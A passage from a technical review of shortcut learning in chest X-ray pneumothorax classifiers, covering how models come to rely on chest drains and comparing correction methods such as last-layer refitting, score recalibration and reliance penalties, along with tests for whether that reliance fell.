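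They did not test the method on real devices, which, unlike the squares, can't be left off an image. In the worked example, a balanced teacher set without drains could contain at most 50 pneumothoraces. Because the method keeps the teacher's images out of the student's training set, using all 50 would leave the student with no untreated pneumothorax to learn from. The teacher would also have trained without drains, so it might mistake a drain's thin edge for a pleural line. Borrowing untreated cases from another hospital would ease the shortage. Boland and colleagues found that a teacher trained on MIMIC-CXR could guide a student on CheXpert, although about 400 images from MIMIC-CXR helped less than about 140 from CheXpert.

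## Correcting only the final layer or the output scores

A network that relies on drains may still have learned a good deal about lungs. In the linear example, standard training gave the lung evidence the right weight, and its only error was the extra weight of 1.10 on the drain. If real networks resemble that example, a developer can leave the encoder alone and correct only the final layer or the output scores. This needs far less computation than retraining, and it works even when the encoder is a foundation model that the developer can't change.

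### Refitting the final layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which has two stages:

1. Train the whole network on all the images with standard training. This stage needs no device labels.
2. Freeze the encoder, discard the final layer and train a new one on a smaller set of images in which the four groups are equally common.

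In the worked example, the second-stage set could contain 50 images from each group. Disease and drain would then be independent, so the best weight for the drain would be zero, and the patient with the faint line would score 67% with or without a drain. Subsampling achieves the same balance but trains the whole network on those 200 images, whereas DFR trains only the final layer on them. In a DenseNet-121, that layer has 1,025 weights, compared with about 7 million in the encoder.

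Even 1,025 weights can overfit a few hundred images. The usual version of DFR therefore adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It also fits the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averages the results. Developers normally take the images for this step from the validation set, because a network that has memorized its training images may produce clearer features for them than for new images.

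Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out why group DRO works. They trained networks in several ways, then refitted the final layer of each. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the photographs and worst-group AUROC for pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, before and after refitting:

| First-stage training | Birds | Faces | Pneumothorax |
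| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 68.9% → 91.1% | 44.0% → 89.4% | 0.688 → 0.716 |
| Balanced by class | 65.4% → 90.4% | 46.1% → 88.3% | 0.713 → 0.725 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% → 89.9% | 90.6% → 91.1% | not tested |

On the photographs, group DRO performed much better than standard training before refitting but had almost no advantage afterwards. If group DRO had helped the encoder learn more about birds or hair color, that advantage should have remained. Its main benefit was therefore a better final layer, using features that models also learn through standard training.

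Refitting also made the length of training less important. Without early stopping, group DRO reached only 68.5% on birds, but refitting the final layer raised this to 88.2%. With standard training, five passes through the data were enough for nearly the best refitted result, and further passes did not make it worse. This would help with device data, where a developer may have too few misaligned images to choose a stopping point reliably.

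The bird result is less impressive because an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, and never trained on the bird dataset, reached 88.2% with only a new final layer. The encoder already had most of the features it needed for the bird task, and is much less likely to have those needed for pneumothorax.

### Why DFR helped less with pneumothorax

Refitting raised the worst-group AUROC for pneumothorax by only 0.028 after standard training and 0.012 after class balancing. Izmailov and colleagues also tested DFR with 40 networks on ChestX-ray14 and found that it often failed to improve them. They suggest that the original final layers already weighted the features correctly.

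The paper gives two reasons why the method doesn't fit this dataset well. There were no known healthy patients with a drain, so the four groups couldn't be balanced. Without such patients, relying on the drain also did not necessarily hurt performance in any measurable group. The aim was therefore to do better on patients without a drain, not to make the classifier ignore drains. Refitting the layer on the whole validation set without balancing worked best. That set had 10,714 healthy images, 300 pneumothoraces with a drain and 204 without.

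This did not properly test whether DFR reduces a model's reliance on drains. Every image with a labeled drain showed disease, so the drain was as useful a cue for the new layer as for the old one. Zhao and colleagues found healthy patients with drains in the same collection, so their absence here was probably due to the drain labels, which covered only patients with pneumothorax.

Kina and Petersen tested DFR more fairly on CheXpert, with all four groups present. For a DenseNet-121, refitting raised the misaligned AUROC from 0.226 to 0.452, still worse than chance, and lowered the aligned AUROC from 0.995 to 0.806. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 across ten runs. With the frozen MedSigLIP encoder, the misaligned AUROC rose by 0.06 and the aligned AUROC fell by 0.16. With MedImageInsight, the misaligned AUROC rose by 0.05 and the aligned AUROC fell by 0.15.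 DFR reduced reliance on drains in all three networks, but mostly by lowering performance on aligned cases.

### Features that mix the disease and the shortcut

A new final layer can only reweight the features the encoder supplies. If a single feature responds to both the pleural line and the drain, lowering its weight reduces the model's reliance on both.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found features of this kind in a skin cancer classifier. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had a colored patch stuck on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group for refitting and testing, they pasted patches into malignant images. Accuracy changed as follows:

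| Group | Standard | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

Refitting set 96% of the final layer's weights to zero. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The equivalent in a pneumothorax classifier would be a feature that responds to the edge of the lung in untreated patients and to the chest drain in treated ones.

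The accuracy figures may have little to do with the patch. The standard network detected malignant lesions about equally often with and without one, so the patch doesn't seem to be why it missed them. A more likely reason is that only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the images used for refitting. That change alone would make the classifier report cancer more often, catching more malignant lesions and misclassifying more benign ones. Balancing the groups for DFR on a pneumothorax dataset changes the disease rate in the same way, so a gain in sensitivity among patients without drains does not by itself show that the classifier relies less on drains.

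The encoder may also have discarded useful information before the final layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore refit the classifier on features selected from every layer of the network. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The method could suit pneumothorax detection, where the evidence may be a line only a few pixels wide.

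### Correcting the scores for prevalence

Kina and Petersen propose leaving even the final layer as it is and correcting the scores, so that they fit one common disease rate instead of each device group's own. The formula for moving a score *r* from one disease rate to another is

*f*(*r*) = (π\*/π_g) *r* / [(π\*/π_g) *r* + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − *r*)]

where π_g is the disease rate in device group *g* and π\* is the common rate that all groups should have. Expressed in log-odds, the formula only adds a constant:

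corrected log-odds = original log-odds + ln(π\*/(1 − π\*)) − ln(π_g/(1 − π_g))

With π\* = 50%, the first logarithm is zero. The second is ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10 for patients without a drain and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for patients with one. The correction therefore moves the two groups by the same amount in opposite directions. For the patient with the faint line, it works out as follows:

| | No drain | Drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
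| Disease rate in training | 25% | 75% |
| Original score | 40% | 86% |
| Original log-odds | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Correction | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Corrected log-odds | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Corrected score | 67% | 67% |

The choice of π\* does not affect how the classifier ranks patients, because changing it shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. With π\* = 5%, the patient would score about 10% with or without a drain. A hospital that wants to read the scores as probabilities should set π\* to the disease rate it expects among its own patients.

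The formula is correct only for a classifier that has fully adopted the training rates. A classifier that already ignored the drain would give this patient 67% with or without one. The formula would then create a shortcut in the opposite direction, changing the 67% to 86% without a drain and 40% with one.

Kina and Petersen therefore fit the correction to the classifier's actual scores. They divide the validation images by drain status, weight diseased and healthy images so that both count equally, and fit a separate curve for each device group. The type of curve they use, beta calibration, has three adjustable numbers:

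corrected log-odds = *a* ln *r* − *b* ln(1 − *r*) + *c*

With *a* = *b* = 1, this is the formula above, and *c* is the constant it adds. Other values of *a* and *b* also correct scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough.

*Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes an earlier method that, unlike these curves, doesn't need each new patient's drain status. It treats each combination of disease and shortcut as its own class, so a classifier for drains and pneumothorax would output four probabilities. Suppose it gives the undrained patient 40% for "diseased, no drain" and 60% for "healthy, no drain". Those groups make up 12.5% and 37.5% of the training set. To correct for a population with four equal groups, the program multiplies the first probability by 25/12.5 and the second by 25/37.5, which gives 0.8 and 0.4. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 67% and 33%.

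That method instead adapts the scores to a new hospital, using a small sample of unlabeled images to estimate how often disease and shortcut occur together there. Where drains predict disease, the scores still depend on them, because a drain can help when the rest of the image is ambiguous.

### Recalibration on real drains

Kina and Petersen tested recalibration on two collections:

| | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
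| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | 2,307 | 577 | 100 |
| SIIM-ACR | 8,460 | 2,115 | 100 |

The AUROC of 0.84 for their CheXpert drain detector is itself uncertain because they measured it on only 60 images. For SIIM-ACR they used the annotations of Saab and colleagues, which do not cover all the training and validation images. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Network and data | Training or correction | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
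| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | Standard | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | Standard | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | Standard | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | Standard | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.893 | 0.731 |

In the first pair of rows, the original scores must have contained evidence about the lungs that was hidden by the effect of the drain, even though a misaligned AUROC of 0.226 suggests that the network had learned to find little besides drains. The correction never uses the image, so it can't have added that evidence. Kina and Petersen conclude that the main fault lies in the final layers rather than the encoder.

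A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that the lung evidence alone separates diseased from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.73, and that its log-likelihood ratio is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. The training proportions justify adding 1.10 to this ratio for patients with a drain and subtracting 1.10 for those without. The aligned AUROC then becomes 0.99 and the misaligned AUROC 0.12. The standard DenseNet-121 scored close to these values, so it relied on drains about as much as its training data justified. A network can therefore do far worse than chance on misaligned cases without having learned anything unusual.

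Recalibration also did much better than DFR, but it received every test patient's drain status, while DFR had only the image. On CheXpert, that status came from the same labels that determined which patients counted as aligned or misaligned, so the test could not reveal wrong corrections caused by drain detector errors. In a hospital, such an error could lower an untreated patient's score instead of raising it.

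#### Too much correction or too little

A classifier that ignored drains should do about equally well on aligned and misaligned cases. Recalibration achieved this for the DenseNet-121 on CheXpert. With both foundation models, though, the misaligned AUROC was well above the aligned one, which suggests that a drain now lowers the score. On SIIM-ACR, the correction was incomplete, and a drain still seems to raise the score.

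In theory, recalibration shouldn't leave such differences. If each device group has a disease rate of 50% and well-calibrated scores, the average scores of its diseased and healthy patients must add up to 1. Suppose these averages are 0.70 and 0.30 with a drain, and 0.65 and 0.35 without. Diseased patients then score 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 higher than healthy ones in aligned cases, and 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35 higher in misaligned cases. The two differences are equal for any averages that add up to 1 in each group. AUROC depends on more than averages, but gaps of 0.12 to 0.16 suggest that the curves fitted on the validation images did not suit the test patients. Chance may also have contributed, because each test group had only 25 images.

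The harmonic mean does not distinguish between these two errors. It is almost the same for recalibrated MedSigLIP (0.81) and the recalibrated SIIM-ACR network (0.80), although a drain probably lowers one model's output score and raises the other's.

### What recalibration cannot change

A more basic limit is that recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients within the group with a drain or the group without one. Suppose two patients without a drain have scores of 0.40 and 0.30. Both scores go through the same curve, which always rises (as long as *a* and *b* are positive), so the first patient still has the higher score afterwards. Recalibration therefore leaves the AUROC within each group unchanged.

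The worked example has 40,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Recalibration can reorder only the 25,000 pairs in which exactly one patient has a drain. The rise in misaligned AUROC comes entirely from such pairs.

In an emergency unit where nobody has a drain yet, such pairs don't exist. Applying the formula there has the same effect as lowering the threshold, since a corrected score of 50% corresponds to an original score of 25%. The hospital would catch more untreated pneumothoraces but also have more false alarms. This may still be worthwhile, because a threshold chosen on a mixture of treated and untreated patients can be badly wrong for untreated ones.

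For such a unit, how well the classifier ranks undrained patients matters more, but Kina and Petersen report only aligned and misaligned AUROC and their harmonic mean. If the correction worked as intended for the DenseNet-121, the AUROC among undrained patients should be around 0.73, the same as before the correction. Recalibration does not repair a network that has learned less about lungs because drains were easier to learn. DFR can change the ranking among undrained patients because it changes the weights on the lung features, though the new ranking may be worse.

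### Matching the scores during training

Kina and Petersen also propose a version that works during training and doesn't require the drain status of new patients. CDAN and MMD make the encoder's features similar for patients with and without a drain. Class-conditional average score matching (CSM) does this only for the final scores. The network minimizes

*L* = *L*_disease + λ (½ *S*_diseased + ½ *S*_healthy)

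where *S*_diseased is the standard deviation of two numbers, the average score of diseased patients with a drain and that of diseased patients without one. *S*_healthy is the same for healthy patients. Suppose the averages are:

| | Drain | No drain | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The penalty is then 0.20λ. It falls to zero when the averages in each row are equal. Because the penalty acts on the scores, a developer can freeze the encoder and train only the layers after it.

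As with class-conditional MMD, a small batch may lack one of the groups, in which case the program skips the half of the penalty that uses that group. A second version (DCSM) avoids this by storing the scores of all the training images and computing the averages from them. It still adjusts the network only through the images in the current batch.

The two versions did better on CheXpert than the other methods that changed the training of the DenseNet-121. The DCSM results for the other networks were:

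| Network and data | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.681 | 0.857 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.773 | 0.890 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.873 | 0.613 |

Both foundation models again did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones. Recalibrating them afterwards widened the gap. For MedSigLIP, the aligned AUROC fell to 0.577 and the misaligned AUROC rose to 0.912. Kina and Petersen leave the reason open.

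Equal average scores are not quite the right target for drains. A working drain removes air, so a classifier that used only the appearance of the lungs could give treated pneumothoraces lower scores than untreated ones. This difference would increase the penalty even though the classifier ignored the drain, and the network could reduce the penalty by learning to raise scores when a drain is present.

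### Penalizing dependence on a drain direction

Another approach identifies how a drain changes the encoder's features and trains the final layer not to respond to that change. Fel and colleagues, from the company Goodfire, call this reliance shaping. They first take the average features of images with a drain and subtract the average features of images without one, using equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients on each side. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction *v* in the space of features. Training then minimizes

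*L* = *L*_disease + λ × average of ν²

where ν measures how much the disease score of an image responds to the drain direction. In the simplest version, ν is the rate at which the score changes as the features move along *v*. For a linear final layer with weights *w*, this rate is the dot product *w*·*v*, and it is the same for every image. When it is zero, moving the features along *v* leaves the score unchanged.

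Other versions multiply this rate by the image's position along *v*, or swap that position with another patient's and measure how much the score changes. With a linear layer, all of them reach zero when *w*·*v* = 0.

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) had already used a gradient penalty to reduce a model's response to the direction representing an image artifact. It also describes a method that requires no further training, which moves each new image's features along the artifact direction to the average position of images without the artifact. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) derived such a direction for pacemakers in CheXpert, but its attempt to correct a model on that dataset targeted image brightness rather than pacemakers.

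#### Why the best drain detector gives the wrong direction

The weights of a linear drain detector trained on the features do not necessarily give *v*, because the features that best detect a drain are not necessarily the ones that a drain changes. Suppose the first feature is the sum of the drain (1 or 0) and the patient's body size, and the second is body size alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel body size, so its weights are (1, −1). A drain changes only the first feature, so the difference of averages is (1, 0).

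A penalty on the detector's direction, (1, −1), would allow a final layer with weights (1, 1), because their dot product is zero. But that layer's score is the drain plus twice the body size, so it still depends on the drain. A penalty on (1, 0) rules this layer out and allows only layers that give the first feature zero weight.

On the bird photographs, Fel and colleagues used a frozen encoder and got a worst-group accuracy of about 90% when they penalized the difference of averages, compared with about 80% when they penalized the direction of a trained detector.

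#### The CheXpert experiment

The test on drains used the frozen RAD-DINO encoder and the 1,152 training images without exceptions to the drain rule. Its baselines are worst-group accuracies of 33.3% after standard training and 56.0% after training on balanced groups. Because the encoder was frozen, the balanced training is in effect the second stage of DFR.

Fel and colleagues computed the drain direction from 600 other images, 150 from each group. With drain labels for these images, every type of penalty closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0%. So did older methods that erase the drain direction from the features instead of penalizing its use.

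They then tried to find the direction without drain labels, with the help of a language model (Claude Opus 5.5):

1. For each of the 120 candidate features, the language model received the five training images in which the feature was strongest, with the relevant area highlighted. It had to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to mark a tube or, in a second version, any cue that was not evidence of pneumothorax.
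2. The researchers kept features with a rating of at least 8. This left 24 features in the first version and 38 in the second, with 18 in common.
3. They ranked the 600 images by the strength of these features, separately for diseased and healthy patients. The top 40% counted as having the shortcut and the bottom 40% as not having it. They discarded the rest.
4. They paired images from the top with images from the bottom. The average difference between the pairs gave the first direction, and the main ways in which the differences varied gave up to seven more.

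Penalizing all eight directions worked better than penalizing one, and several versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

The experiment shows that a penalty can make up for training data without any exceptions to the drain rule, which group DRO and JTT can't do. A developer still has to find some exceptions, because they made up half of the 600 images used to compute the directions. With drain labels, the researchers could also have used those images to refit the final layer directly. The results don't show that the penalty beats balanced data, because each test group had only 25 patients and the researchers chose the penalty strength and the number of directions on an equally small validation set.

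#### Using the penalty while the encoder trains

If the encoder is frozen, the penalty changes how much the model relies on the drain, but the drain can still be decoded from the features, so a device output can keep using them. If the encoder is also trained, it can avoid the penalty by representing the drain differently.

Fel and colleagues observed this on bird photographs in which the background predicted the label perfectly. When they kept the penalized direction fixed, the encoder gradually moved the background information to another direction, where the penalty did not apply. Recomputing the direction during training largely solved the problem. Updating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%.

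Erasing the background from a middle layer was less reliable. After one such method, a newly trained linear detector could barely find the background in that layer, but a nonlinear one still found it with an AUROC above 0.98. Two layers later, linear detectors worked again. A drain detector may therefore stop working only because the information has moved, so a developer who fine-tunes the encoder should recompute the drain direction often and measure the effect on misaligned cases.

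## Testing whether dependence on devices fell

A shortcut can raise overall AUROC, so a higher AUROC doesn't show that a correction worked. Brown and colleagues left out selected patients to make age a stronger predictor of pleural effusion, and the mean AUROC for effusion rose from 0.882 to 0.901. Developers therefore need tests that measure reliance on devices. The table lists six in a sensible order. The first three need only scores, diagnoses and device labels, while the others also need edited images, disease outlines or new data.

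| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in each of the four groups | Errors no longer follow the device | Whether treated disease looks different |
| AUROC among patients without a device | The classifier ranks untreated patients well | Whether a device would change the score |
| Association between score and device, given the disease | Scores vary little with the device among patients with the same diagnosis | Opposite effects that cancel out |
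| Paired images that differ only in the device | The device itself doesn't change the score | Whether the editing changed anything else |
| Localization | The score responds to the diseased area | Whether the device also counts |
| Other hospitals | The result isn't peculiar to one hospital | Reliance on devices, if they predict disease there too |

### The worked case

Zhao and colleagues applied most of these tests to their pneumothorax classifier. A clinician asked a coding agent (Claude Opus 4.6) for a model that would not rely on chest drains. The agent trained a drain detector on NEATX, used it to pseudo-label the training images, and combined four techniques. Two of them, group-balanced sampling and gradient reversal, target the model's reliance on drains. The other two, mixup and label smoothing, are general remedies for overconfident scores. Mixup trains the network on blends of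 two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, and label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range.

### Errors in the four groups

At its default threshold, the corrected classifier had these accuracies:

| | Drain | No drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 55% | 68% |
| Healthy | about 80% | 85% |

The figure for healthy patients with a drain follows from the overall specificity of 84% and the share of healthy patients who have a drain. The worst-performing group is now patients with treated pneumothorax.

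Zhao and colleagues also counted the errors attributable to drains. They first measured the share of false positives that occurred on images with a drain. About 16% of healthy patients had a drain, so if drains played no role, about 16% of false positives would show one. The share was 40% before the correction and 19% after it. A healthy patient with a drain was 3.5 times as likely to get a false positive as one without before the correction, and 1.2 times as likely afterwards.

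The share of missed pneumothoraces that had no drain fell from 84% to 32% after the correction. The sensitivities imply that about 40% of all pneumothoraces had no drain, so this share would also be about 40% if the classifier missed pneumothoraces with and without drains at the same rate. Before the correction, the classifier missed those without drains at about eight times the rate of those with drains. Afterwards, the ratio was about 0.7.

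The share of errors that involve a device can also fall because the model makes more errors in other patients. If 40 of 100 false alarms occur in patients with a drain, adding 110 false alarms in patients without one lowers the share to 19%, even though patients with drains still have 40 false alarms. Developers should report the number of errors in each group along with the shares, using a threshold fixed beforehand.

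A remaining gap between groups also doesn't prove that the classifier uses the device. The 55% for treated pneumothoraces might be due to a drain now lowering the score, or only to drained pneumothoraces being smaller and harder to see. Brown and colleagues found that a skin classifier was much less sensitive to acne in older patients and that its features encoded age strongly. But when they trained versions that encoded age to different degrees, the gap didn't change systematically, so a shortcut based on age was probably not the cause.

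### Ranking patients without a device

The next test computes AUROC using only diseased and healthy patients who have no device. It comes closest to the intended use, finding a pneumothorax that nobody has treated yet. Zhao and colleagues found that it rose in every collection they tested, including these three:

| Collection | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
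| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

These are large gains where they matter most, but they don't measure reliance on drains. None of these patients has a drain, so a drain can't affect the ranking. A classifier could reach 0.96 here and still add a fixed amount to the score of every patient with a drain. Conversely, recalibration can remove that added amount without changing this AUROC. The new classifier is better at interpreting the lungs themselves, perhaps because it could no longer rely on drains, or perhaps because up to 30 rounds of tuning improved it in general.

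The test also depends on accurate drain labels. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the drains in the worked example of 400 images and makes no other errors. The supposedly drain-free set then has 65 diseased patients, 15 of them with a drain, and 155 healthy ones, 5 of them with a drain. The pure drain rule would score 0.60 on this set, when it should score 0.5. Missed drains inflate the score of a classifier that relies on drains, and can make the improvement look smaller than it is.

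### Association after accounting for disease

Among all patients, even a classifier that ignores drains will tend to give higher scores to people who have one, because more of them are ill. Partial correlation removes this part. Zhao and colleagues predict both the disease score and the drain detector's output from the true disease label, subtract these predictions, and correlate what is left. With *s* for the score, *d* for the drain and *y* for the disease, the result equals

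(*r_sd* − *r_sy* × *r_dy*) / √[(1 − *r_sy*²)(1 − *r_dy*²)]

where each *r* is an ordinary correlation. In the worked example, the correlation between drain and disease is 0.5. Three simple classifiers would get these values:

| Classifier | Ordinary correlation with drain | Partial correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure drain rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lungs only, right 70% of the time in every group | 0.20 | 0 |
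| Average of the two | 0.77 | 0.69 |

For Zhao and colleagues' classifier, the partial correlation between the score and the drain, controlling for disease, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. Squaring these values shows that the share of the score's remaining variation associated with the drain fell from 28% to about 0.5%.

An earlier version of the study, which developed the classifier on SIIM-ACR with the same four techniques, had a weaker result. The partial correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The share of false positives with a drain fell from 60% to 31%, where about 10% would have indicated no reliance on drains. How well the four techniques work together seems to vary a good deal with the data.

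The partial correlation of 0.07 may also understate the remaining dependence. It pools diseased and healthy patients, so opposite effects can cancel, and the group accuracies suggest that some of this happened. When there was a drain, the classifier was slightly more likely to report disease in healthy patients but less likely to report it in patients with pneumothorax. Computing the correlation separately for each diagnosis would show how much of the fall comes from cancellation.

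Another problem is that the same detector labeled the drains for both training and testing. Its 97.1% accuracy in a held-out test is little evidence of how well it works on healthy patients or at other hospitals, because NEATX contains only images labeled as pneumothorax. If the detector misses a certain type of drain, the training may not have discouraged the network from using it, and the test can't detect any remaining reliance on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be noisy. A few hundred test images on which a person has marked the drains would be a better safeguard than a larger set with pseudo-labels.

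### Why a probe for drains doesn't settle it

Training a new classifier (a probe) to find drains in the features tests decodability, which is whether the features reveal the drain. This is a different property from reliance, which is whether the disease score changes because of the drain.

A model can rely little on a device even when a probe can easily decode it. In the linear example, the drain has no effect on the output of a disease layer that gives the drain number a weight of zero, even though a probe can find the drain every time. Similarly, Brown and colleagues' networks that encoded age about equally well differed greatly in how much their performance varied with age.

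Low decodability isn't sufficient to show that dependence fell either. Suppose one feature responds only to the most visible fifth of drains. On a set where half the patients have a drain, the best probe is right 60% of the time, which looks close to chance. The disease layer can still give that feature a large weight and raise the disease score to almost 100% for one in five patients with a drain.

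If the features contained no information about the drain among patients with the same diagnosis, the score couldn't depend on it, but adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), new probes did worse after adversarial training but could still recover the attributes it had targeted. Probes can help explain why a correction failed, but they are poor evidence that it succeeded.

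### Paired images

The most direct test changes only the device. Weng and colleagues describe taking a test set in which disease and shortcut are balanced, using an image editor to flip only the suspected shortcut in each image (for example, by removing a pacemaker), and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. The latching score used with group DRO instead edits the disease and measures the change in the device.

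A developer should report the average change in score caused by the drain separately for diseased and healthy patients, with its sign, because a drain shouldn't lower the score either. It also helps to compare this change with the difference in average score between diseased and healthy patients, because label smoothing and similar techniques pull all scores toward the middle. This shrinks every difference, including the one caused by the drain, without making the classifier less dependent on the drain.

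Xing and colleagues point out that pairs made by editing the suspect feature can reveal a shortcut without an unbiased test set, which isn't always available. Ordinary accuracy can't detect the shortcut if the test set has the same bias as the training set.

*RadEdit* uses a different kind of image pair to show how much an ordinary test can miss. It edited X-rays to remove the pneumothorax but keep the drain. Only 1% of images in the CANDID dataset show a drain without a pneumothorax, so the real test set had just 16 such cases, while editing produced 628. The edited images no longer show a pneumothorax, so a classifier that relies on the lungs should change its answer.

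| Model | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, edited images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier trained on CANDID | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Model trained on SIIM-ACR to classify and to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The two models performed similarly on the ordinary test. On edited images, the first gave a false alarm more than four times out of five. The second model also serves as a control, because if the editing had left traces that look like disease, it should have failed too. Its remaining drop of 12 points may come from the drain or from imperfect edits. The models differed in training data as well as task, so the comparison doesn't prove that outlining caused the difference.

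Tests that use edited images depend on the quality of the edits. Erasing a drain may also blur the pleural line it crosses, and Xing and colleagues note that their method rests on strong assumptions that nobody can check directly from ordinary data. Automatic checks of the edits can also fail, as Kumar and colleagues' device classifier did until they retrained it with edited images.

A control edit is an easy precaution. If erasing a drain lowers the average score by 0.20, and erasing a strip of the same size elsewhere in the chest lowers it by 0.05, then roughly 0.15 is due to the drain. A radiologist should also look at a sample of the pairs without knowing which image is the original. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test with paired images, which would be the most useful addition to their evidence.

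### Localization and attention maps

Localization tests check whether the area that most affects a model's score matches an expert's outline of the disease. Zhao and colleagues ran one on pneumothorax images from five collections, and in all five their classifier located the disease better than medical foundation models did.

This is weak evidence about the correction's effect, because it compares the corrected classifier with other models and not with the uncorrected version. The classifier might have located the disease equally well before the correction. Two of the sets were also small, with 75 images from ChestX-Det and 18 from CheXlocalize.

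Even a good comparison of this kind can mislead. A drain often ends inside the pneumothorax, so a map can highlight the right area when the classifier is responding to the drain. A more basic problem arises in untreated patients, where the classifier can treat the absence of a drain as evidence against pneumothorax. The map cannot highlight a missing drain, so it can highlight the pleural line even when the classifier misses the pneumothorax because there is no drain.

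*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods on models deliberately trained to use a known artifact. The methods were ineffective when the person using them didn't know what artifact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the image also indicated that a model depended on an artifact when it did not.

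*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts across a whole dataset instead of one image at a time, so a few striking examples are less likely to mislead readers. It still describes its evidence as correlational. A map that highlights a drain is a good reason to run the paired test, but the test is still worth running when no drain is highlighted.

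### Other hospitals

A classifier that has stopped relying on drains should stay accurate at hospitals where doctors use them differently. But accuracy on external data isn't enough to show that the reliance is gone, because drains predict pneumothorax at almost any hospital, and a classifier that relied on them could still score well. Each hospital's results therefore need to be divided into the same four groups.

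Zhao and colleagues did well to report drain-free AUROC for each collection separately. Nagoya and VinDr-CXR are more convincing tests than SIIM-ACR, because SIIM-ACR's images come from the same NIH collection as the training data, ChestX-ray14.

Pooling images from different hospitals can create a new shortcut. *RadEdit* describes a COVID-19 classifier trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. The classifier was right on 99.1% of test images from the same two sources, but when the researchers edited the disease out of 2,774 positive images, it recognized only 5.5% of them as negative. It had evidently learned to tell the sources apart. The mixed test alone would have favored this classifier over a better one, trained on positive and negative images from a single source, which scored 74.4% on the mixed test but 76.0% on the edited images.

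### Uncertainty in small groups

Misaligned patients are rare, so the most important results often rest on very few images. If a classifier is right on 14 of 25, its accuracy is 56%, but the 95% interval runs from 37% to 73%. (This is the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better than the usual plus-or-minus formula.) The drain experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* had groups of this size. The interval narrows slowly:

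| Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |
| 56 of 100 | 56% | 46% to 65% |
| 224 of 400 | 56% | 51% to 61% |

As a general rule, quadrupling the number of patients halves the width of a confidence interval, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies that submit AI devices for approval to provide these intervals. Pedersen and colleagues had only four patients with pneumothorax in one collection, and warned that the resulting curve was very uncertain.

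Worst-group accuracy has another problem, because it is the lowest of four noisy estimates. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70% in all four groups, and each group has 25 patients, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 61%. With 100 patients per group, it will average about 65%. Readers therefore can't directly compare worst-group accuracies from studies with different group sizes.

#### Comparing two models on the same patients

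When two models are tested on the same images, only the images on which they disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose the old model is right on 10 of 25 images and the corrected model on 14. If the corrected model gets the same 10 right and 4 more, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. If the models disagree on 12 images, with the corrected model right on 8 and the old model right on 4, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about four times in ten.

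For AUROC and partial correlation, the bootstrap is more convenient. The program resamples the test set with replacement, keeping its size the same, then computes the measure for both models and records the difference. Zhao and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so a single interval that narrowly excludes zero would deserve some suspicion.

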